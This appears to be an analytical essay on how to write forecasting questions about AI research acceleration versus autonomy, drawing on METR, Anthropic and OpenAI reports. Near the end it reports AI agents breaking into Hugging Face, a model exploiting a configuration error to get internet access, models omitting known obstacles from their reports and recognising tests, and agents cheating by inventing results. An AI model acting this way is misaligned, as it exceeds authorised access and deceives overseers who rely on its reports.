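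Strictly speaking, 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's sentence was true. But no one can measure research progress to within 2%, and METR's published interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of exactly 2 would be hard to apply even if its wording were perfect, and "two years of progress in one" leaves several things open:

- **The comparison.** METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past, which gives 1.9 or 1.97. Anthropic's statement in August was about how fast the work would go without AI. By the calculation above, METR's published figures imply a factor of only about 1.6 on that comparison, so they don't contradict Anthropic.
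- **The kind of progress.** The pace may have doubled on benchmarks and not on research that is harder to score.
- **The models.** Scores for internal models can cross a threshold that public models haven't reached.
- **The date.** The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

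The last ambiguity mattered most in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a stock-market filing on 2 November, the company wrote that it might soon reach the threshold but had not determined that any current model exceeded it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). METR published its assessment three days later. In an updated filing on 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold as met, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

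A question about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed would have resolved NO if it closed on 9 November and YES a day later, even if Claude had not changed in between. Playtech.ro describes Anthropic's decision as a reassessment of future risk that doesn't necessarily reflect a new technical advance, and reports that there is no evidence of a system that can improve itself autonomously.

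Anthropic also had reasons to want either answer. Crossing the threshold creates expensive obligations, which is a reason to delay declaring that it has been crossed. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan, and investors would presumably welcome signs that the plan is working. These incentives are a good reason not to let a bet depend on Anthropic's declaration alone, though they don't show that it judged dishonestly.

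### An intern, a rating and a percentage

OpenAI defines the "automated research intern" it announced on 6 September as doing only well-defined research tasks. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. The definition therefore excludes the most open-ended parts of research.

OpenAI's intern milestone also doesn't seem to require a success rate. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. OpenAI's announcement could still be accurate, since an intern may need help with most assignments. But forecasters would learn very little about work without human input from a question that resolves when OpenAI announces the milestone.

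In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It is the first model OpenAI has released with this rating. Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks, which describes five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed |
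| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build models for data-science competitions |

The debugging test comes closest to ordinary research, because the model has to work from messy code and logs. But OpenAI chose the failed experiments, and each presumably has a known cause. In the other four tests, the model has a score to improve. The threshold is about how much more OpenAI's researchers achieve with the model's help. None of the five tests measures this directly, so OpenAI has to infer it. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience from using the model inside the company, but outsiders don't have that experience.

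His account mentions outside evaluations of the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none of its ability to improve AI. He also reports that OpenAI softened some of the wording about self-improvement on launch day. If a question relies on a document like this, its criteria should specify which version counts, and someone should save a copy.

The rating is still some evidence. It brought closer monitoring of the model, so OpenAI had a reason not to give it without good grounds, and GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not receive it. However, the rating was for the "first released model", and OpenAI could have had an unreleased system at this level for months. If so, a question about when AI reached High would resolve on the release date instead of the date AI first had the ability.

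Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring autonomy. Its scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached this level for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

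The word "most" could obscure a person's essential contribution. If Claude completes 90% of a task and a person supplies the idea that makes it work, the task might still count as AL4. As with any prevalence question, the percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides up and weights the work.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. If the raters recognised all genuine AL4 work but wrongly rated one in eight of the remaining tasks as AL4, the index would show 26% when the true figure was about 15%. The bias could also run the other way, and a steady bias would distort the trend less than the level. But Anthropic's models changed between February and August, so the raters may have changed too.

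Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The rise is steep, but with so little data, any date extrapolated from it depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August passes 50% around February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes it in October 2026. Neither curve can show when work would move from AL4 to AL5, the step that removes people from the process.

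### What outsiders could check

Most existing data on AI R&D automation come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how companies use AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes metrics to track how much of the research AI has taken over, whether this speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the results. The metrics include the capital share of research spending, how researchers use their time, and incidents in which AI subverts human control. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations start collecting these figures, with support from governments.

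How researchers spend their time seems the most useful measurement for judging autonomy. If people stop writing code but spend just as long choosing experiments and interpreting results, AI has taken over the programming but not the research. If that time also falls while good results keep coming, that would be evidence that the research needs less human input. It wouldn't be proof, because a person can change a project's direction in five minutes.

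The capital share is the fraction of spending that goes to things like computing power instead of staff. It should rise as AI replaces people, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its computing budget and keeps the same researchers doing the same jobs, the share rises to about 95% without any automation.

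Outsiders could check some of these measures, though rarely without the company's help:

| Measure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores | Public models, but not internal ones |
| Share of research that AI leads | A random sample of logs, if the company shares them |
| Researchers' time | Confidential staff surveys, if the company allows them |
| Capital share of spending | Published accounts, if they separate research staff from computing |
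| Subversion incidents | Cases that affect other organisations or that the company discloses |

The sample of logs may be the most practical. Anthropic already passes its agents' actions through a monitoring system before they take effect, and Business Today reports that it analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. An auditor could draw 200 tasks at random from those that Anthropic's models rated AL4, and ask experienced researchers to rate them again without seeing the models' ratings. If the researchers agreed on 160, the estimated agreement would be 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious bias, and the auditor could publish the result without revealing what any task was about. The auditor would also need a sample from the other levels to find work that the models had rated too low.

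Public models are much easier to test, but a question limited to them can miss recent progress. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who looks only at public models can still make a case that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hasn't otherwise changed. Anthropic's internal models make that case much harder to defend. If such models are six months ahead of public ones, a question about public models that closes in December 2027 would measure what companies could do in June 2027. A question that includes internal models avoids this delay, but outsiders will learn the result only if the company discloses it.

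Company policy could also prevent the event forecasters are waiting for. Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it has no plan to let Claude design and build future frontier models fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. It is considering a policy change to preserve human control. If Anthropic keeps to this, a question about whether Claude has built its successor without people would resolve NO however capable Claude becomes.

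## Why do the two kinds of question get different answers?

METR's investigation of Anthropic supported a YES on acceleration and a NO on autonomy for the same company at the same time. Questions about acceleration ask how much faster AI research goes because of AI. Questions about autonomy ask whether an AI can complete a long research project with nobody helping. It's tempting to treat either one as proof of the other, but all four combinations are possible:

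| | AI can't complete a long project alone | AI can complete a long project alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI hasn't sped up AI research** | The arrival of reasoning models | Long projects that are too costly or have no bearing on AI |
| **AI has sped up AI research** | Anthropic in autumn 2026 | No confirmed case yet |

Reasoning models belong in the first cell because people, not AI, were behind the acceleration that Epoch AI measured.

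METR had warned about the combination before finding it at Anthropic. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up the research before fully automating it.

The reverse case is easiest to find in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. But according to a passage quoted in *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of the post, "not that much of currently done AI R&D" is straightforwardly work of this kind. An agent could therefore do months' worth of programming alone while AI research continued much as before. Similarly,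 GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems unaided, but the solutions didn't make the next model easier to train.

Cost can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can complete a project alone for $2 million, and a human team can do it for $500,000. An existence question about autonomy would resolve YES, but no company would replace its team. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting AI research as automatable only if AI matches human researchers at equal cost. It adds that even then, people might keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption.

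### How much faster?

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a project by a factor s, and the steps have to happen one after another. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

For example, if AI takes over 90 days of work in a 100-day project and does it ten times as fast, that part takes nine days. People still need ten days for the rest. The project then takes 19 days instead of 100, which is 5.3 times as fast, and people are doing the work for more than half of that time.

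| Share of the work AI does | Speed of AI compared with people | Speed-up of the project | Human share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Instant | 2 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 times as fast | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | Equally fast | 1 | 0% |
| 100% | Half as fast | 0.5 | 0% |

In the third row, research goes 50 times as fast, but a question that forbids all human contact would still resolve NO. In the last two rows, AI needs no human input, but research is no faster or even slower.

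The formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, also shows how little automation a modest speed-up requires. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. AI could achieve this by doing 41% of the work instantly and none of the rest.

### What the formula leaves out

Computing power is the most important omission. If waiting for experiments takes up 60 of the 100 days, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 1.7 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier, more detailed models that account for this by combining the share of tasks AI has automated with the computing power available for experiments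 and for running the AI itself.

But AI might also need fewer experiments. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 reached the expert's scores with less than half the computing time. If that carried over to real research, the 60-day wait would fall to about 26 days.

The formula also assumes that work happens in sequence. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that people can usually split a month-long software task into pieces. For example, one person can build a shop's checkout while another builds its inventory panel. A thousand agents could therefore finish a project sooner even if none works faster than a person. But *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and computing power brings more and more loss and repetition. Both arguments are plausible, because building a shop is easy to divide into parts, while a thousand agents looking for one good idea may mostly find the same bad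 ones.

Finally, faster labour isn't the same as faster progress. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a rough idea of the difference. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises total research effort by that input's share of spending. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share stayed constant:

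- Doubling what researchers get done would raise research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.
- Raising effort by a factor of 1.7 would require researchers to get 1.7³, or about 4.9, times as much done.
- The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would raise effort by a factor of about 2.3.

The last figure is fairly close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so the employees' answers and METR's figure may be less contradictory than they look. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, though, because the polls were informal and the share probably wouldn't stay constant.

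### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even fully automated research can slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their main model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

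1. **The return to research.** This is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the number is about 1.
2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research a company gets done with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.

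The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must increase research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on this number. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. In a simplified version of this loop, an initial 10% improvement would lead to a further 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, levelling off at a total of about 23%.

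This estimate is probably too high for the whole period, because people tend to overstate their own productivity. But it could be too low for today, because it averages over 16 points and the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

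Seven weeks later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. This doesn't contradict them, because Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, and METR's figure doesn't show what would happen if those stopped growing.

An acceleration can also stop early. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double its speed.

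AI could also become much better at research whose results are easy to check, without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A question based on coding or maths benchmarks could then resolve YES years before one based on research that takes judgement.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model took three months to build, for example, there would be only eight rounds in two years. Progress could still be extremely fast, since growth can be faster than exponential without running away.

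### What forecasters expected from autonomous research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey that kept the two kinds of question separate. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast.

They measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

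| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

So both groups thought that even if AI could do a month of open-ended research better than people, there was roughly a four in five chance that progress would not triple in speed.

But the threshold was higher than "three times as fast" suggests. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, so better algorithms would have to provide most of the increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold each year and algorithms improve threefold. If training compute kept growing at that rate, algorithms would have to improve five to six times as fast as they do now for effective compute to grow three times as fast. So a forecaster could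 expect AI to double or triple the pace of research on algorithms and still answer NO.

However, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not under a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The surveyed experts evidently saw a big difference between completing a month-long project and replacing the people who decide which projects to do. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected this by 2027.

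With only 18 participants, the exact figures don't mean much. The median of eight people can depend on one or two answers, and METR saw signs that participants interpreted the concepts differently.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts about AI research have changed a lot since then. In May 2026, Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would be possible by the end of 2028. In October, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He cited creative-seeming results in mathematics and rapid improvement on TasteVal. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that TasteVal didn't require any model to train a new AI or decide how to change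 itself.

The table lists these forecasts alongside others on acceleration, autonomy and RSI:

| Source and date | Event | Forecast | Condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | 18 participants |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Judges rule that at least 10 of 20 top AI papers were mostly autonomous | 11% for papers from December 2026 | 25 traders, play money |
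| Manifold, March 2026 | Three self-improvement cycles "with no human intervention between them" | 26% before October 2027, 44% before October 2028 | Two traders, play money |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | About 30% by the end of 2028, up from 15% | Figure from the online summary |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" | 30% for 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | Doesn't require anyone to use it this way |
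| Clark, October 2026, in NDTV | "Full RSI" becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than 2028 | No probability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Will likely arrive at some point in 2027" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | A range instead of a single estimate |
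| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" | No exact figure |
| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | An AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" | March 2028 | A target, not a probability |

Metaculus also has questions on OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement. The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra presumably settles the question on the High threshold, but a YES wouldn't mean that AI no longer needs human researchers.

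Some sceptics are hard to include in a table because they don't give a date or a probability. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", which no one could score as a forecast. *Lossy self-improvement* makes the more testable prediction that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

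### Wording or belief?

Many of these forecasters could agree with each other. Someone could accept the 11% for Jaff's bet and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because the bet covers papers from December 2026 and depends on how researchers choose to work. Someone could also agree with Clark that an AI able to build its own successor is likely by 2028 and still bet that no company will announce one, because Anthropic says it has no plan to let Claude build its successor without substantial human oversight.

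The term "RSI" adds to the confusion because people use it to mean different things. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list uses that range from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. The blog post *2027* (therandomarchivist) reports that in October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as just stepping onto an "RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which counts as RSI under the loosest definition but not under the strictest, because researchers are still involved.

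Sometimes a single sentence covers both kinds of question. According to the same blog, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Suppose there is a 20% chance of full automation and a 70% chance of dramatic acceleration. The chance that at least one happens is then at least 70%, and a reader who remembers only "fully automate" would greatly overestimate the chance of autonomy.

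To find differences of belief, we have to compare forecasts of the same event. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance below 50%. But even this disagreement could be due to wording, because the first forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone believes that:

- there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down,
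- there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and
- a slowdown would reduce the chance to 10%.

The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. This person could agree with both forecasts. A slowdown is a realistic possibility. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for one, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

The Manifold question on three self-improvement cycles shows a clearer disagreement. Its description includes a prediction from the forecasting project Future Shock, which expects the event in July 2027, give or take six months. Market prices implied only a 26% chance before October 2027. But the market had only two traders and a total volume of 189 units of play money. Its prices also implied the same 50% chance by the end of 2029 and by the end of 2030, which leaves no chance of the event first happening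 in 2030. Probably nobody had corrected one of the prices, so this market is very weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have differed most clearly from its own earlier ones. The Independent reports that an update in late December 2025 moved the project's dates later, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction became "around 2030". In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made little change. In November, after METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

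Changing the forecast was reasonable because the evidence was surprising. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November was less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But a forecast that moves three years earlier after one report could easily move later again after another.

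### From a speed-up to a researcher

The November forecast also requires inferring autonomy, which METR didn't find, from the acceleration METR estimated. Lifland and colleagues do this by extrapolating recent improvements in research taste, the productivity gains that employees report, and Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research is led by AI. They also run their full model and keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. These methods give dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

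The methods are only partly independent, because most assume that recent trends at one company will continue, and several use estimates from the same METR report. The full model gives its earliest date, February 2027, when it has to match only the speed-up of 1.7 in November. If it also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moves later, because that implies slower growth.

The speed-up alone can't show whether AI will be able to do research without people. A speed-up of 1.7 could come from AI that does 41% of the work instantly but will always need people for the rest. It could also come from AI that does 60% of the work about three times as fast, takes on more every month, and might soon need nobody. Anthropic's benchmark scores this autumn could look the same in either case.

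## How would a sound question for the next 12 to 24 months be written?

To tell these two cases apart, someone has to let the agents do the research without people and see what they produce. Such a trial is expensive, so question writers should first check whether its result would change anyone's mind.

### Choosing what to ask

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for writing such questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried it on the debate about AI and human extinction. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much a YES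 or a NO would change their own probability of extinction.

A question's *value of information* is how much its answer is expected to change people's minds. A question about an event that would change everyone's mind but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

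Only eight people supplied the ratings. They predicted how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Even their best question achieved only about 6% of the maximum possible value, so one question is unlikely to settle a large dispute.

For AI research, the interviewers should talk to people on both sides. Many sceptics would dismiss a high benchmark score, and many believers would dismiss a failure by an outdated model with poor software. A good question has to avoid both objections. It also helps to start from a decision, such as whether a government should require AI companies to keep people in charge of research. The forecaster Nuño Sempere complains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023)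 that AI questions are rarely tied to decisions.

### An illustrative question

The question below is only an illustration. No platform has opened it, and no institute has agreed to run the trial.

**Will an AI agent, without human help, write acceptable papers on at least five of ten unpublished research questions by the end of 2028?**

- An independent research institute runs the trial. The question names the institute from the start, and the institute takes no money from AI companies.
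- By 1 March 2028, research teams in at least five fields offer at least 40 questions that they have answered in unpublished papers. Each project must require only a computer. The institute draws ten questions by lot.
- Before the draw, the institute chooses one AI agent to take the test.
- For each question, the agent gets one written instruction, 14 days, and $10,000 for model use and computing. Nobody contributes to the research after that instruction.
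- Three named experts grade the agent's paper alongside two human papers, one by the team that offered the question and one on a similar topic. All three papers have the same format, and the experts don't know who wrote which.
- A paper passes if at least two of the three experts would accept it for a good journal or leading conference in its field.
- The question resolves YES if at least five of the agent's ten papers pass, and NO if fewer do. It is void if the experts pass fewer than five of the ten papers by the original teams.
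- All runs end by 31 July 2028. By 30 November, the institute publishes every instruction, log, paper and grade, including those from failed runs. The question resolves on 31 December 2028.

The rule about the original teams' papers protects against a standard so harsh that human researchers would fail it too. If good human papers pass 80% of the time, the rule has less than a 1% chance of voiding the question. If they pass only 60% of the time, the chance is about 17%.

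Teams in the new trial would have to agree to make their own papers public by November 2028 so that the logs can be published. In the original shadow evaluations, one of the two human papers was still private when the results came out, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. Teams should also disclose which AI services they used. Without that disclosure, a company whose model had already been exposed to the answer could face the same dispute as Anthropic did over its enzyme.

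People still choose all ten questions, and the trial leaves out laboratory science. A YES would therefore not show that AI can do research in the broadest sense, but it would cover most of what a researcher does after choosing a question.

### Why five out of ten?

Suppose an agent would pass on a share p of all questions like these. Its chance of passing at least five of ten random ones is:

P(YES) = the sum of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 10

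C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of ten. The table shows this chance for three success rates and several pass marks. A 30% agent produces a good paper now and then, and a researcher might reasonably hand a project to a 70% agent. The last column shows how much a forecaster who starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be a 30% or a 70% agent should expect that belief to change, which is a simple measure of the value of information.

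| Passes required | YES for a 30% agent | YES for a 50% agent | YES for a 70% agent | Expected change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 83% | 99% | 32 points |
| 5 | 15% | 62% | 95% | 40 points |
| 6 | 5% | 38% | 85% | 40 points |
| 7 | 1% | 17% | 65% | 32 points |
| 8 | 0.2% | 5% | 38% | 19 points |

With a mark of eight, a 70% agent would fail 62% of the time. A NO would lower the forecaster's belief in the 70% agent from 50% to only 38%, so we would probably learn little from the trial. With a mark of five, a NO lowers that belief to 5%, and a YES raises it to 86%.

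Marks of five and six are equally informative, differing only in which error is more likely. Five seems better because the rest of the design already makes a NO more likely. The agent gets one attempt and no help, the experts may be strict, and the strongest models may not be available.

### The clauses that writers leave out

Any model qualifies if outside researchers can use it by 1 April 2028, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Naming today's leading companies instead could exclude a newcomer. Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, avoids naming companies by defining a "leading lab" as one that has recently carried out a training run at least 1% as large as the biggest ever. This definition is sensible, but companies may not publish the figures needed to resolve the question.

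The institute can test other agents for comparison, but only the one it chose in advance can settle the question. If five 30% agents took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed. For the same reason, only the first completed trial counts.

Anyone may build the scaffold, including the company that made the model, but they must finish it before the draw. It may contain general advice about research but nothing about a particular question. The choice of builder is open because, if a run failed with a poor scaffold, sceptics and believers could argue over whether the scaffold was to blame. When Kirgis et al. surveyed colleagues, two-thirds thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run, and in an early pilot GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use the team's scaffold effectively. The institute must publish the scaffold so that readers can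 see how much human knowledge went into it.

An intervention is any message, edit or choice a person makes after the first instruction that could affect the research, including picking the best of several drafts. The agent may download material from the web but may not send messages or post anything, which stops it from asking a person for help. Staff may repair the machines and software they supplied, logging each repair and giving the agent back the lost time. Repairs can still disrupt the agent's work. In the shadow evaluations, a fix for a software bug reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. The agents lost some of their working memory with each reset, though the team doubts that this changed the results.

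An agent fails any question on which it cheats, for example by inventing results, finding the team's unpublished answer or interfering with the grading. Discarding these runs instead can change a result completely, as METR's task-length estimates showed. Before the experts see a paper, technical staff rerun its main experiments and compare its claims with the logs. This check matters more as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

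If nobody runs the trial, or the institute doesn't publish the evidence, the question is void. Resolving it NO would make forecasts reflect doubts about funding as well as doubts about AI. For example, if a forecaster thinks an agent has a 60% chance of passing but the trial has only a 50% chance of taking place, a default NO would lower the forecast to 30%. The simplest protection is to open the question only once the institute has funding for the trial.

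### What a resolution council should decide

Sempere words many of his questions so that a "resolution council" can settle them with a subjective judgement when no other source exists. One example is when an AI will first write a paper that could appear in a good humanities journal, which he suggests resolving by "credible expert assessment of whether it could". If nobody had submitted such a paper, a council could still settle a question that would otherwise have no answer.

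The council could also rule on whether an agent *would* have passed a trial that never took place, but forecasters would then be predicting the council's guess. Sempere himself says that asking a council about the dangers of large training runs "defeats the point a bit", because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than other forecasters.

In the illustrative question, the council therefore rules only on whether an intervention, cheating or a qualifying pause took place. Its three named members, with two named substitutes, decide by majority and publish their reasons. They don't trade on the question. They also don't grade the papers, because the experts in each field know far more about them.

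### What if AI companies pause?

A deadline in 2028 assumes that companies will keep training and releasing models until then, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

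OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). A question about whether OpenAI would release a new version of Astra by 31 October 2026 would have resolved NO, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI was unable to build one.

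The delay is some evidence about autonomy, however. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". An agent needs that ability to work for two weeks without supervision, but a forecasting question should distinguish it from the ability to have good scientific ideas.

More delays seem likely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases. The illustrative question therefore needs a pause clause, which has to settle three things:

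- **Whose pause counts.** Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. When only one company pauses, the institute can test another company's model. The clause therefore applies only if at least two of the three companies with the best public models pause.
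- **What a pause is.** OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August but continued smaller ones. In OpenAI's *pacing our model development*, the company stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The clause should count a halt to training a company's most capable model, or a decision to withhold it, if the reason is safety or the law. Commercial delays don't count.
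- **How long it must last.** OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is about 3% of a two-year window. The clause requires at least 90 days at each company between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2028.

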